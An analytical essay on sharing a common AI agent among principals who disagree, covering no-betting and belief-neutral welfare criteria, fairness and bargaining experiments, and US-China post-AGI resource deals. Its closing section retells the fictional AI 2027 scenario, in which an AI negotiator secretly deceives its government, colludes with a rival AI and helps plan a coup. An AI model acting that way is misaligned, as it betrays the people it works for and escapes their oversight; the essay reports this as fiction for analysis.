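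The test is much less useful against one-sided mistakes. Critch's podcast guest put the chance of a leak at 5%. If the host is happy to record either way, both would still want the interview with a shared estimate of 5%, so the interview passes the test, at least if nobody counts the neighbour as involved. The later deal, in which the guest accepts $20 to give up $100 of compensation for a leak, fails because the guest gains only if the chance of a leak is below 20% and the host gains only if it is above 20%.

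Another weakness is that a deal can pass the test on hypothetical credences that neither party finds plausible. In one of the paper's examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income and consider a joint investment. It would leave Abigail with 3 units and Bart with none in state 1, the reverse in state 2, and each of them with 4 in state 3. Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2. The investment passes because both would gain if all three states were equally likely, even though both consider state 3 impossible. Someone drafting an agreement could therefore get a bet through the test by adding a large reward for everyone in a case that nobody expects. To prevent this, the parties would have to settle which possibilities count before they apply the test.

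The test can also limit what a middleman earns from other people's disagreements. The no-betting paper proves that when people make a trade that fails the second condition, a bookmaker who knows their utilities can use it to design further bets that they will all want to take and that guarantee the bookmaker a profit. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) deals with a similar problem in mechanisms that collect payments in advance from participants who disagree about the chances of success. Each participant can expect to get the money back, even if the mechanism gives nobody anything of value. The paper uses no-betting dominance to define a revenue benchmark that excludes this income. A company running a shared agent for Alice and Bob could similarly charge them for the cake bet, since each would expect to gain 7 from it.

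### The belief-neutral criterion

No-betting dominance does not rank the pillow bet below leaving the pillow alone. Both men want to bet, so neither option dominates the other. Brunnermeier and colleagues wanted a criterion that would rank the bet lower. They assume a planner who is sure that somebody's beliefs are distorted but doesn't know whose. The planner treats every weighted average of the parties' credences as reasonable, which here means any probability from 10% to 90% that the pillow contains down.

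The criterion has two versions. The first requires an agreed way of adding up utilities. One option is *belief-neutral superior* to another if its expected total utility is at least as high under every reasonable belief and strictly higher under at least one. Leaving the pillow alone is superior to the bet because it saves $50 under every reasonable belief.

The second version doesn't need agreed weights. An option is *belief-neutral inefficient* if, under every reasonable belief, some alternative would make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. The alternative can differ between beliefs. If the planner uses Stiglitz's credences, for example, Wilson could hand over $80 and spare the pillow. Stiglitz would gain $80 instead of $35, and Wilson would lose $80 instead of $85. An option is *belief-neutral efficient* if no reasonable belief allows such an improvement.

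The cake bet is inefficient in this sense. If red really has a 90% chance, the bet is worth 27 to Alice and only 3 to Bob. The robot could instead ignore the colour, give Alice the whole cake with 70% probability, and otherwise cut it in half. This would still be worth 27 to Alice, but 6 to Bob. If the chance of red is between 1/3 and 2/3, the even split is at least as good as the bet for both owners and better for at least one. The even split is belief-neutral efficient, so it ranks above the bet under this criterion.

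The criterion gives no answer when the parties disagree about whether a bet wastes anything. In a variation on the story, Wilson is 90% sure that the pillow contains poison, and removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100 to him. Cutting it open loses the pair $35 on average by Stiglitz's credences but gains them $85 by Wilson's. Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene in such cases. Many disagreements about AI could be like this. For example, one government might expect a costly joint test to reveal a serious danger while the other expects it to find nothing.

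### The case for letting people bet

A trade between people who disagree can be partly a bet and partly insurance. Brunnermeier and colleagues weigh the reduction in risk against the losses from speculation. The no-betting test also allows many trades that share risk, as it does for Agnes and Barry. But Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the test may be too restrictive for people without precise credences, who may want to trade to protect themselves against their own uncertainty. Governments trying to predict what a new AI system will do could well be in that position.

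Bets can also encourage useful research. In markets where everyone starts with the same beliefs, people have too little reason to gather information, because their trades reveal part of it to others for free. Brunnermeier and colleagues accept that the hope of winning bets can offset this, and that the extra information helps other people insure themselves. This argument is weaker for a shared agent, because the belief-weighted rule doesn't reward research done after signing.

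The most basic defence of ordinary Pareto optimality is that people are entitled to act on their own judgement. If Alice may prefer apples to bananas without justifying herself, perhaps she may also act on her own forecast. On one reading of expected utility theory, credences are just part of a mathematical description of a person's preferences, so there is no reason to respect them less than tastes. In the no-betting paper, Gilboa and colleagues call this view coherent but point out that people treat credences and tastes differently, since they ask experts how likely something is but not what to enjoy.

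They also limit the defence to people who bet what belongs to them. They would find it troubling if a pension fund offered its members half the market's return and explained that it had adopted an unusually optimistic belief on their behalf. A government that stakes its citizens' influence over a shared AI system is in much the same position, and so is an AI negotiator that stakes its principal's influence.

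Brunnermeier and colleagues admit that their criterion is paternalistic, since it ignores what people prefer according to their own beliefs. They try to limit this paternalism. The criterion doesn't condemn a person for putting most of her savings into one company, however unwise that looks, because her choice involves no conflict with another person's beliefs. The planner also needs evidence that beliefs are distorted. For example, people tend to invest heavily in their own employer or profession and lose money by it, and neither insurance nor inside knowledge can explain this.

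Two governments negotiating over a shared agent have no such planner above them. They would have to agree to restrict their own bets, and each would expect to be worse off as a result. If Alice is as sure of her forecast as she claims, she will think that banning the cake bet only protects Bob from his own mistake.

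## Which losses people accept: experiments on luck, bets and fair division

Alice thinks Bob doesn't need protection from his own mistake, but other people may see his loss differently. Nobody has tested how people would divide control of the future. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which people either decide whether winners should share money with losers or divide something between themselves.

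### Winners and losers of the same gamble

In *Just Luck* (2013), Cappelen, Konow, Sørensen and Tungodden asked participants to choose between a safe sum and a gamble. They then paired the participants and had either a member of the pair or a spectator with no money at stake divide each pair's total earnings. Someone who judges fairness ex ante would leave the earnings alone, because both people had the same opportunities, while someone who judges it ex post would split the total equally.

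Many participants considered only the opportunities people had, but most favoured some redistribution. Many also treated luck differently from choice, evening out earnings between a lucky and an unlucky gambler but not between a gambler and someone who had played safe.

Bortolotti, Kölle and colleagues (2025), in *Social Risk, Fairness Types, and Redistribution*, built on this design. Their spectators were 353 students in Cologne, who divided money between pairs of Americans recruited online. Each American had chosen between 100 tokens for certain and a gamble that paid 300 or nothing. Most spectators followed one of four patterns:

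- *Libertarians* left the earnings as they were.
- *Egalitarians* always divided them equally.
- *Choice egalitarians* divided them equally only if both people had made the same choice.
- *Insurers* divided them equally whenever one person had gambled and ended up with nothing.

The gamble came in three versions. In the first, a computer draw decided the outcome and affected only the gambler. In the second, the draw also determined what a third person earned. In the third, the third person chose between splitting 600 tokens equally with the gambler and keeping them all. The possible payoffs to the gambler were the same in every version.

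Adding up the patterns gives the share of spectators inclined to divide the money equally in each situation:

| Situation | Computer draw | Draw also affects a third person | Third person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both gambled, one won and one lost | 69% | 68% | 70% |
| One gambled and lost, the other played safe | 32% | 38% | 52% |
| One gambled and won, the other played safe | 15% | 19% | 21% |

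The cake bet most resembles the first row, since Alice and Bob both gamble and one of them ends up with nothing. If people see it that way, about seven in ten would want the winner to share. But Alice backed red and Bob backed green, so a choice egalitarian might say they made different choices. Then only the egalitarians and insurers, 32% of spectators in the first version, would want an equal division. Public support for the belief-weighted rule could therefore depend on whether people see the principals as having signed the same agreement or backed different forecasts.

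The second row shows that people also care about who caused a loss. Spectators were much more likely to help a losing gambler when another person had caused the loss by keeping the tokens, although the help came out of the other stakeholder's earnings and not from the person who had kept them. The Gini index of inequality, which is 0 if both people get the same and 1 if one gets everything, averaged 0.83 before the spectators acted. Afterwards it averaged 0.52 in the first version, 0.48 in the second and 0.41 in the third.

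Gamblers who depend on another person's choice also face unknown odds, which might explain the extra sympathy for them. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this in a follow-up where gamblers knew how many of four possible partners would share. They estimated that 22% of spectators were insurers, compared with 29% when the odds were unknown, and the overall mix of patterns did not differ significantly. They conclude that spectators saw a breach of fair procedure, because people who trust others expect them to reciprocate.

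Spectators knew the chance of winning or, in the third version, how many of the four partners the gambler had expected to share, but this made no systematic difference to their decisions. They were no less generous to people who had taken a long shot. However, the two people in a pair always faced the same odds or held the same belief, so no spectator had to choose between a good predictor and a bad one, which is the comparison the belief-weighted rule makes.

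### Blame for being wrong

In *Free to Fail?*, Bartling, Cappelen and colleagues (2023) studied attitudes to mistaken beliefs directly. More than 14,000 Americans took part in two experiments as spectators, each responsible for a person choosing between $4 for certain and an even chance of $10 or nothing. The spectator knew that this person would gamble because they were wrong about the odds, but would prefer the $4 if they knew the truth.

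In the first experiment, about 85% of the spectators who could correct the mistake did so, but only about a third of those who could remove the gamble and impose the $4 did. The second experiment gave similar results. It also added a group who had to pick one of the two options for the person, and about 70% of them picked the $4. Many Americans therefore seem to think the safe option is better for the mistaken person but are unwilling to force it on them.

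It hardly mattered whether the person had miscalculated the odds or been misinformed by someone else. This suggests that most people would want Critch's podcast host to warn the guest about the recording service, even if the guest could have looked it up, but that far fewer would want somebody to cancel the interview. Rules that forbid bets might meet the same resistance, since they also remove an option that both parties want.

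The experiment is a limited guide to shared agents for two reasons. First, it measured whether spectators would help someone before a choice, and people who would correct a mistake beforehand might still refuse to make the winner compensate the loser afterwards. Second, the spectators knew the true odds, but when two governments disagree about a new AI system, there may be nobody who can tell them which is right.

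People can be much less forgiving when bad circumstances lead to bad choices. Critch told Filan that people's priors come partly from their genes and early culture, which they did not choose. Andre (2021), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, tested a similar case, with effort instead of beliefs, in experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Two workers did the same task. A lottery set one worker's pay at $0.50 per piece of work and the other's at $0.10. Spectators then decided how much each should earn.

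In one condition, workers chose how hard to work before they knew their pay rate. In the other, they knew their rate first, and people on the high rate did about three times as much work as people on the low rate. A spectator who attributed this difference to the lottery would have given the low-rate worker more in the second condition than in the first. On average, spectators gave no more, and the sample was large enough to rule out an increase of even 0.8 percentage points of the workers' total pay.

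The spectators understood that pay affects effort, and even slightly overestimated how much. But they couldn't know how hard their worker would have worked at the higher rate. When Andre told some of them, those who learned that their worker would have done more gave that worker considerably more money. A minority of spectators accounted for most of this change. Andre estimates that 28% of people want to reward what workers would have done in equal circumstances, while 40% want to reward what they actually did. The rest either never redistribute or always divide the money equally.

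A principal with poor priors is in a similar position to the badly paid worker, because nobody can show what Bob would have believed if he had grown up in Alice's family or read the same reports. If people treat beliefs as Andre's spectators treated effort, they may accept Bob's losses as his own doing. This is consistent with the sympathy for unlucky gamblers, because in that case spectators could see that two people had taken the same gamble and differed only in luck.

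People may also let consent justify more inequality than it should. *Choice and Personal Responsibility* (Cappelen, Fest and colleagues, 2022) found that spectators accepted more inequality between two workers after a nominal or forced choice than after pure luck. According to Andre, some of these workers could choose only between two identical alternatives. Outsiders might therefore hold a small country to an agreement it signed only because the alternative was an arms race it would lose.

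How someone handles one risk can also affect how others treat their losses from an unrelated one. *Luck, choice and responsibility* reports an experiment in which people could suffer two independent kinds of bad luck but could control only one. When spectators decided how much to compensate someone for the uncontrollable kind, they took into account what that person had done about the other. A government that took a reckless risk elsewhere might similarly get less sympathy for an honest error in its forecasts.

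*Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing* reports three studies in which people held agents more responsible for bad results if the agents had deliberately stayed ignorant than if they were ignorant by accident. This was partly because participants assumed that the deliberately ignorant agents had suspected the truth. When the researchers specified what each agent believed, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

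This seems to conflict with Bartling and colleagues' result that the source of a mistake hardly matters. The results may differ because Bartling's spectators could prevent a loss to the mistaken person, whereas these participants were assigning responsibility for harm that had already happened. If a principal refused to look at the other side's evidence, people might still warn them before they signed but have little sympathy if they then lost.

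### What people choose when they bargain

Spectators have nothing to lose, so they may be more generous than the parties themselves. In *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, Navarro and Veszteg (2020) had 210 people in Paris and Tokyo, almost all students, bargain in pairs for real money. The participants ran imaginary chicken farms, and each pair had five minutes to divide 150 hens. Each egg earned one euro cent or one yen. They could chat and make as many offers as they liked. If they failed to agree, each got a smaller number of hens that the researchers had fixed in advance.

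The researchers created 12 versions of the problem by varying how many eggs each person's hens laid, what each person would get without a deal, and whether high earnings were taxed. Both people could see all of this, and an on-screen calculator showed what any division would earn them.

About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. In the version with identical farms, about nine in ten pairs divided the hens equally. Across all versions, the most common result was equal earnings. The egalitarian solution instead equalises people's gains over the disagreement point, which is what each would get without a deal. For example, suppose two people are dividing 150, and without a deal one would get 90 and the other 30. Equal earnings would give them 75 each, while equal gains would give them 105 and 45.

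A related rule, *deal-me-out*, divides earnings equally unless that would leave someone below their disagreement payoff. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. In the example, the result would be 90 and 60. The table compares the rules by how often agreements matched them exactly and by their average distance from the agreements.

| Rule | Exact matches | Average distance |
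|---|---|---|
| Equal earnings | 45.5% | 20.6 |
| Deal-me-out | 43.0% | 11.7 |
| Nash | 27.7% | 17.3 |
| Egalitarian (equal gains) | 24.4% | 15.2 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 12.7% | 17.3 |

The exact matches add up to more than 100% because the rules often give the same answer. Equal earnings is the most common result but fits poorly on average, because pairs who reject it can end up far from it.

The agreements were consistent with several standard axioms. A tax that affected only earnings above what people had been agreeing on barely changed the agreements, as independence of irrelevant alternatives requires. A tax that made the usual equal division impossible reduced the taxed person's earnings, as individual monotonicity requires.

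The pairs' choices clearly violated scale invariance. When one person's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the Nash solution still gave each person 75 hens. Most pairs gave 50 hens to the owner of the better layers and 100 to the other, so that both earned the same. They could equalize earnings because money gave them a common unit. Two principals who want different things from a shared agent have no such unit, so they may both want an equal division and still disagree about which division is equal.

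Some people even accepted less than their disagreement payoff, the amount they would get without a deal. In one version, the disagreement payoffs were 180 for one person and 30 for the other, while an equal division would give each of them 100. In more than half of the agreements in this version, someone got less than their disagreement payoff. Equal agreements became less common as equality cost the stronger party more. When it would cost them 17% of their disagreement payoff, 32% of agreements were exactly equal. The share fell to about 19% when the cost was 44%, and to zero when it was 62%.

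The same wish for equality can prevent an agreement. In 64% of the pairs that failed to agree, the weaker party refused to earn less than the stronger one, even if the stronger party's first offer was better than no deal. Critch worried most about failed deals, and a rule people consider fair would not prevent one if the stronger side preferred to leave.

Other experiments suggest that people bargain less hard than theory predicts. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, call this a recurring puzzle. When two people divide a fixed sum of money and neither is averse to risk, the Nash solution gives a party an extra 50 cents for every extra dollar in their disagreement payoff. According to Navarro and Veszteg, earlier experiments by Anbarci and Feltovich found an increase of about 35 cents, and Navarro and Veszteg's own participants responded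 even less in most versions.

### How far the results carry over

Participants in Paris earned an average of €11.25 from all their bargaining, plus €7 for turning up. In the version with disagreement payoffs of 180 and 30, the weaker party could gain at most 30 cents or 30 yen from a deal that left the stronger party no worse off. With sums this small, insisting on equality costs very little. A government might accept an unequal deal if refusing it meant war. But it might also resist inequality more fiercely, because an unequal share of control could be permanent. The experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

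The bargainers also got a new partner every round, so someone who did badly could do better a few minutes later, whereas a principal whose priority weight has fallen to 1% may never regain the lost weight. Spectators who redistribute money can fully reverse a loss, but Bob can't get back the years that a shared agent spent pursuing Alice's goals.

Bargaining power can also be more equal in experiments than outside them. Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2018), in *Efficiency versus Equality in Bargaining*, chose free-form bargaining partly because it puts neither side at a strategic disadvantage. Outside the laboratory, one side often has less time, worse advisers or fewer ways to make an offer.

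The most serious gap is that none of these experiments combines lasting disagreement about facts with a division that depends on who turns out to be right. The farmers saw the same numbers, and Bartling and colleagues' spectators knew the true odds. Experimenters could easily run the cake bet itself with people who sincerely disagree about a future event. Spectators could then say whether the winner should share, and the experimenters could vary whether the loser had been careless, misled or merely unlucky.

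Until someone does this, the percentages are not a sound forecast of how people would vote on a shared agent. The more reliable finding is that people judge losses of the same size differently, depending on whether the loser took the same risk as the winner and whether another person let the loser down.

### Three ways to disagree with the rule

Someone who rejects the belief-weighted rule may dislike unequal outcomes, object to the procedure, or regret having lost. Each explanation requires different evidence.

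If the principals dislike unequal outcomes, the rule already allows for that, since their utility functions can include it. If a whole cake were worth less than 20 to each owner when the other got none, neither would want the bet, however confident they were. The farmers who gave up money for equality seem to have had preferences like this, although some may just have given in to a stubborn partner. But the rule counts only the principals' values, so if the owners are happy to bet and only the neighbours find the result unfair, the robot will ignore the neighbours.

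A person who objects to the procedure might accept the same unequal outcome if it came about differently. Bob might be willing to toss a coin for the whole cake but object to losing it because Alice had hidden a photograph of it from him. The best evidence for this kind of objection is the extra help that spectators gave when a person rather than a computer caused the loss. This objection is harder to build into the rule because a utility function in Desai and colleagues' model can cover everything that happens while the agent runs, but not what happened before its first observation, which is when Alice hid the photograph.

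Bob approved of the bet, knew how it worked and would have kept the whole cake if it had been green, but he could still regret the bet after losing. The experiments on spectators cannot measure this regret, because spectators have not lost anything. If losers could always reopen the agreement and get half, the bet would be worth no more to either owner than an even split, and it might no longer keep them from leaving.

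Even Bob may not know which of the three explains his complaint. Asking Alice would help, since she has no loss to regret. If she has the whole cake and still thinks the division was unfair, his complaint is probably about more than regret.

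## Dividing future resources between the United States and China

If the robot gives Alice the whole cake, Bob can complain and perhaps win some of it back. A country that lost a race to build the most powerful AI might never get that chance, so its government would need to secure a share of future resources before anyone knew who would win. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers such a deal between the United States and China. It comes from Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

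The two governments would make the deal before or early in an *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems and decades of progress happen in a few years. The country that came out ahead might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology or power large enough to take control of nearly all resources. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives an earlier version of the argument, in which each country would rather have a guaranteed 20% of everything than a 20% chance of it all.

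Such an advantage may not be possible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the winner would have to be able to limit the damage from retaliation, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. Forethought assumes that, without a deal, one of the two countries will certainly gain this advantage.

### What each side would accept

In Forethought's example, each country starts with 10 units of resources. The winner of the race ends up with 10,000 and the loser with 1. Both countries value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is as good as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit is worth 0 and 10,000 units are worth 4.

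If the United States has a probability p of winning, the race is worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. At even odds, it is worth 2 to each. A guaranteed 100 units is also worth 2, so each country should accept any guaranteed amount above 100. In general, the least that each would accept is:

United States: 10^(4p)

China: 10^(4(1 − p))

At even odds, the two minimums add up to 200 units, which leaves 9,800 to bargain over. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times its minimum. Both countries would also accept any other split that gives each at least 1%, but negotiators with different ideas of fairness might still fail to agree on one.

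The surplus shrinks as one country becomes more likely to win:

| Chance that the United States wins | US minimum | China's minimum | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both countries prefer an even split to racing as long as each one's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%. Outside that range, the stronger side demands more than half.

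These figures depend heavily on how much the countries dislike risk. If the value they placed on resources grew with the square root of the amount instead of the logarithm, each would demand about 2,550 units at even odds, and the surplus would be only 4,900. If they were indifferent to risk, each would demand about 5,000 units and they would gain nothing from a deal. A government that mainly wants its country to survive and prosper may well be as cautious as Forethought assumes. But a government that wants to spread its ideology as widely as possible might value the last thousand units as much as the first.

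Forethought also thinks a deal would benefit everyone else. A single ruler could impose narrow values on the whole world, and nobody could leave. If there were two systems, people could compare them, and the two could trade and compete peacefully.

### Shared uncertainty and the cost of waiting

The two countries in this example agree on the odds. They both gain from a deal because neither knows who will win and both dislike the risk. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can agree on the chance of a fire and still both want the policy. Critch's belief-weighted rule would never change the countries' priority weights, since they make the same predictions. With equal weights, a shared agent would give each country half, regardless of who would have won.

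People can also insure each other against uncertainty about how rich the future will be. In Forethought's example, two people will each have 100 units in a rich future and 10 in an equally likely poor one. One is risk-neutral, and the other is more cautious, with logarithmic utility. They agree that the cautious person will pay 30 units if the future is rich and receive 8 if it is poor. This raises the risk-neutral person's expected holding from 55 units to 66. For the cautious person, the original prospects were worth as much as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the new ones are worth as much as a guaranteed 35.5.

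Forethought argues that the US-China surplus tends to shrink over time, whatever the current odds. If both countries expected the chance of an American victory to be higher next year, they would already have raised their estimate, so today's estimate must equal the average of next year's possible estimates. A graph of the surplus against that chance is dome-shaped, so the average surplus across next year's possible estimates is lower than the surplus at today's estimate. For example, suppose the chance is 50% today and will be either 90% or 10% next year. The surplus would fall from 9,800 to 6,016 either way.

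The stronger side may still want to wait. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning and the two countries always split the surplus evenly. Forethought's formulas give the United States 5,789 units today and China 4,211. By next year, the United States' chance will be either 95% or 65%, with equal probability, which would give it either 8,154 or 5,186 units. It values that prospect as much as a guaranteed 6,503, so it would rather wait than accept 5,789 now. Waiting is worth only 2,981 to China. Because 6,503 and 2,981 add up to less than 10,000, both countries would prefer a deal today that gave the United States 6,750 and China 3,250.

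Waiting harms both sides here only by adding risk, because neither knows how good its terms would be in a later deal. That deal would still divide all 10,000 units.

### When both sides expect to win

Two governments in a race might each expect to win. Forethought doesn't calculate this case, but its formulas can be applied to each side's own estimate of its chances. If each government is 90% sure of winning, each demands 3,981 units, for a total of 7,962, so a deal is still possible. If each is 95% sure, each demands 6,310, for a total of 12,619. That is more than there is to divide, so no fixed split satisfies both. A fixed split can satisfy both only if each is at most about 92.5% sure, the level at which each demands half.

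In the cake example, disagreement led to a deal because it made both owners prefer a bet to an even split. For the two countries, the race is the bet and the deal is the safe split. Confidence makes the bet more attractive in both examples, so it helps Alice and Bob reach an agreement but stops the two governments from reaching one. Sharing information would leave Alice and Bob with less to bet on, but it could make two overconfident governments willing to negotiate again.

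A decision to race would fail the no-betting test, which requires a single shared belief under which both countries prefer the race to an even split. The United States would prefer the race only if the chance of an American victory were above 92.5%, and China only if it were below 7.5%.

The 92.5% limit also depends on logarithmic utility. With square-root utility, an even split becomes impossible once each side is more than about 70% sure of winning. If the countries are indifferent to risk, almost any overconfidence on both sides rules out a deal.

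Fear of a shared disaster, by contrast, makes a deal easier to reach. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on chips that could enforce agreements about AI, assumes that an uncoordinated race carries a significant risk of catastrophe for both sides, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over the AI systems. Suppose there is a 3% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with 1 unit, and each is 95% sure of winning if there is no disaster. Each then demands about 4,850 units, so an even split is possible again.

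*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers are likely to dismiss this danger as science fiction. That could make them less likely to start a preventive war, but it could also lead them to underestimate the risk of AI that nobody controls. The paper adds that states might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if they could see an intelligence explosion under way.

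Overconfident governments could also agree to a split that depends on who wins. Suppose the winner keeps 9,000 units and gives the loser 1,000. A government that is 95% sure of winning would value this as much as a guaranteed 8,060 units, which is more than the 6,310 it would demand to give up the race. The belief-weighted rule, with equal starting weights, would leave the winner 9,500. The 9,000-1,000 agreement also passes the no-betting test against an ordinary race, because at even odds each side would value the agreement at 3,000 units and the race at 100. But both countries would still be racing, and the loser would have to rely on the winner to hand over the 1,000 units.

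### Making the agreement hold

Suppose the two countries agree on an even split, and one later becomes certain that it could seize everything. Breaking the agreement would double its resources. On the logarithmic scale, that is a gain from 3.7 to 4, much smaller than the gain from 2 to 3.7 that the agreement gave it at even odds. But it would still gain, and by then the other country might be unable to retaliate. A reader of Forethought's summary of the article, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken their earlier promises.

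Cheating is less tempting if it might fail. If a failed attempt would leave the cheater with 1 unit, a country with half of the resources would cheat only if it thought its chance of success was above 92.5%. The threshold would be 75% for a country with a tenth of the resources and 50% for one with a hundredth. A very unequal deal therefore gives the weaker side more reason to risk cheating.

Patell and Guest explain why it is hard to believe an American promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Governments usually keep such promises partly to protect their reputation, but a country with a decisive advantage might no longer need anyone's goodwill, and its voters might not punish a broken promise that benefited them. Spending money to show good faith doesn't help much, because an aggressive government has even more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive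 war, so it would spend just as much and wait. Leaders can also change, or become more aggressive once dominance is within reach.

But a promise doesn't have to be completely reliable. If a broken deal would leave a country with 1 unit, an even split is worth signing for a country with a 50% chance of winning the race if it thinks the deal is more than 54% likely to hold. A country with an 80% chance of winning would need to be 87% sure.

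Forethought suggests several ways to enforce a deal, including *balanced growth*, in which both countries expand in proportion and retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each can observe the other's resources and capabilities, no single breach is decisive, and both care enough about future cooperation. Cold War nuclear weapons treaties similarly relied on satellites and inspections. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences to keep both sides vulnerable, and each country could likewise leave the other a way to disable its AI systems. The main weakness is that a country might develop a decisive technology in secret.

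*Staged renegotiation* would limit the first deal to, say, resources likely to be useful within 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be. But whichever country was stronger when the first deal expired would demand better terms. If the United States had a 99% chance of winning by then, it would want more than 91% of everything. Both countries might also race to improve their positions before then, which could cause the deal to collapse early.

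AI systems could also hold the governments that own them to a deal. A government might give such a system the power to retaliate if the other side broke the deal, or to damage its own side if its own side did. In Forethought's example, the system would have to destroy more than half of a successful cheater's resources to leave the cheater with less than the 5,000 units it had before cheating.

The other country would need to check that this system worked as described. Patell and Guest consider similar restrictions on what AI systems will help their owners do, and note that a rival would have to confirm that the known systems had the restrictions and that no secret systems existed. Anyone with access to a system's internal parameters can often remove its restrictions with little effort. Each system would also have to refuse to help build a successor that lacked them. If these refusals worked,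 they could lock in bad rules as firmly as good ones. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that even ordinary legal commitments would be less credible if AI systems would break the law for their owners.

Finally, the two countries could build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military force run by AI systems that have to uphold the treaty. In the past, everyone would have tried to capture a force that powerful, but Forethought thinks a jointly designed AI could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to check. The countries could also merge some of their functions, as members of the European Union did with trade policy. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that both countries back a single leading AI company.

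In a discussion of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, one commenter suggested building a single superintelligence that would pursue the good of everyone, which would also solve the enforcement problem. The two countries would then be principals of the same agent. Another commenter replied that if the countries could cooperate that well, they should agree not to build a superintelligence until there was broad agreement on how to make it safe.

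Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work, but is more hopeful than not. The two governments have so far discussed much smaller steps. In November 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) described a planned dialogue for sharing testing methods, with a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen that month, the US Treasury Secretary said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

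### Deciding too early

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people would make enormously important decisions before they were wise enough. A party might later realize that it had reasoned poorly, even given what it knew at the time. For example, someone might sell a claim to vast resources because they couldn't imagine what they would do with them. The winner of the race would probably regret having shared, but that alone wouldn't mean the deal was a mistake when it was made.

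Governments could make this mistake too. The large surplus in the example comes from assuming that the second 5,000 units are worth far less to a country than the first. The country's leaders might change their minds about that after longer reflection.

Forethought uses the example of Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for an equal share of national wealth. According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares and sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A government negotiating over AI would have far better advice than those citizens, but it would also give up resources on behalf of people who had never considered the question, including future generations.

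To reduce the danger, Forethought suggests requiring parties to show that they understand a deal before they can sign it. This might work for individuals, but it's hard to see who could test the governments of the United States and China.

Another safeguard is a *voiding clause*, which cancels a deal if one party seriously misjudged it. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake, and Forethought thinks deals about the distant future could have much broader grounds for cancellation. The parties could let a future AI model decide whether the deal had been a bad idea when they made it. But whichever country won the race would have a strong reason to claim that it had misjudged the terms, and the clause could give it a legal excuse to break the deal.

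A cap seems more promising. Forethought suggests that nobody should be able to commit more than, say, 10% of their eventual resources. If the United States and China followed this rule, the winner would keep about 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000, as in the agreement that two overconfident governments might accept. At even odds, each side would value this as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units, compared with 100 for an ordinary race and 5,000 for an even split. On the logarithmic scale, the capped deal achieves 87% of the gain from an even split, and the winner gives up much less if sharing turns out to have been a mistake. As before, the difficulty is making the winner hand over the resources it promised.

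A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggested that some agents might not need to sign a deal in advance. After enough reflection, they might share with the losers because they would have agreed to do so beforehand. The commenter accepted early deals as a backup, as long as they gave way to this unsigned sharing if it worked.

### The settlement in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a settlement comes late, and AI systems negotiate it. China falls behind in the AI race and wants an arms control treaty, but the United States isn't interested. The story then splits into two endings. In one, China offers major concessions for a pause, and the leaders of the top American AI company ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the other, the two countries' AI systems are about equally capable for a time, but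 the governments still can't agree, because neither wants to be seen giving in or trusts the methods for checking compliance.

If Forethought's argument is right, the weaker side should be able to offer enough to make an early deal worthwhile for both. The story shows how pride and distrust, which Forethought's calculation leaves out, could prevent such a deal, though it is not evidence of how governments would behave.

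In the second ending, the two countries' AI systems make their own deal in July 2028. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its owners. The Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly doesn't care about China and approaches Safer-4 without its government's knowledge. They divide the resources of space according to relative power, through something closer to a game-theoretic calculation than a negotiation, so Safer-4 gets most of them and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 also agrees to let Safer-4 overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few percent more of those resources.

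The United States is already in the stronger position, so it gets better terms than it could have expected if the two sides had been evenly matched. But China's weaker position hurts it less than its negotiator, the AI system DeepCent-2, which keeps China's share for itself. The Chinese government sees only a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries almost everything they want. In 2030, a coup that the two AI systems have been planning for years removes the Chinese government from power.

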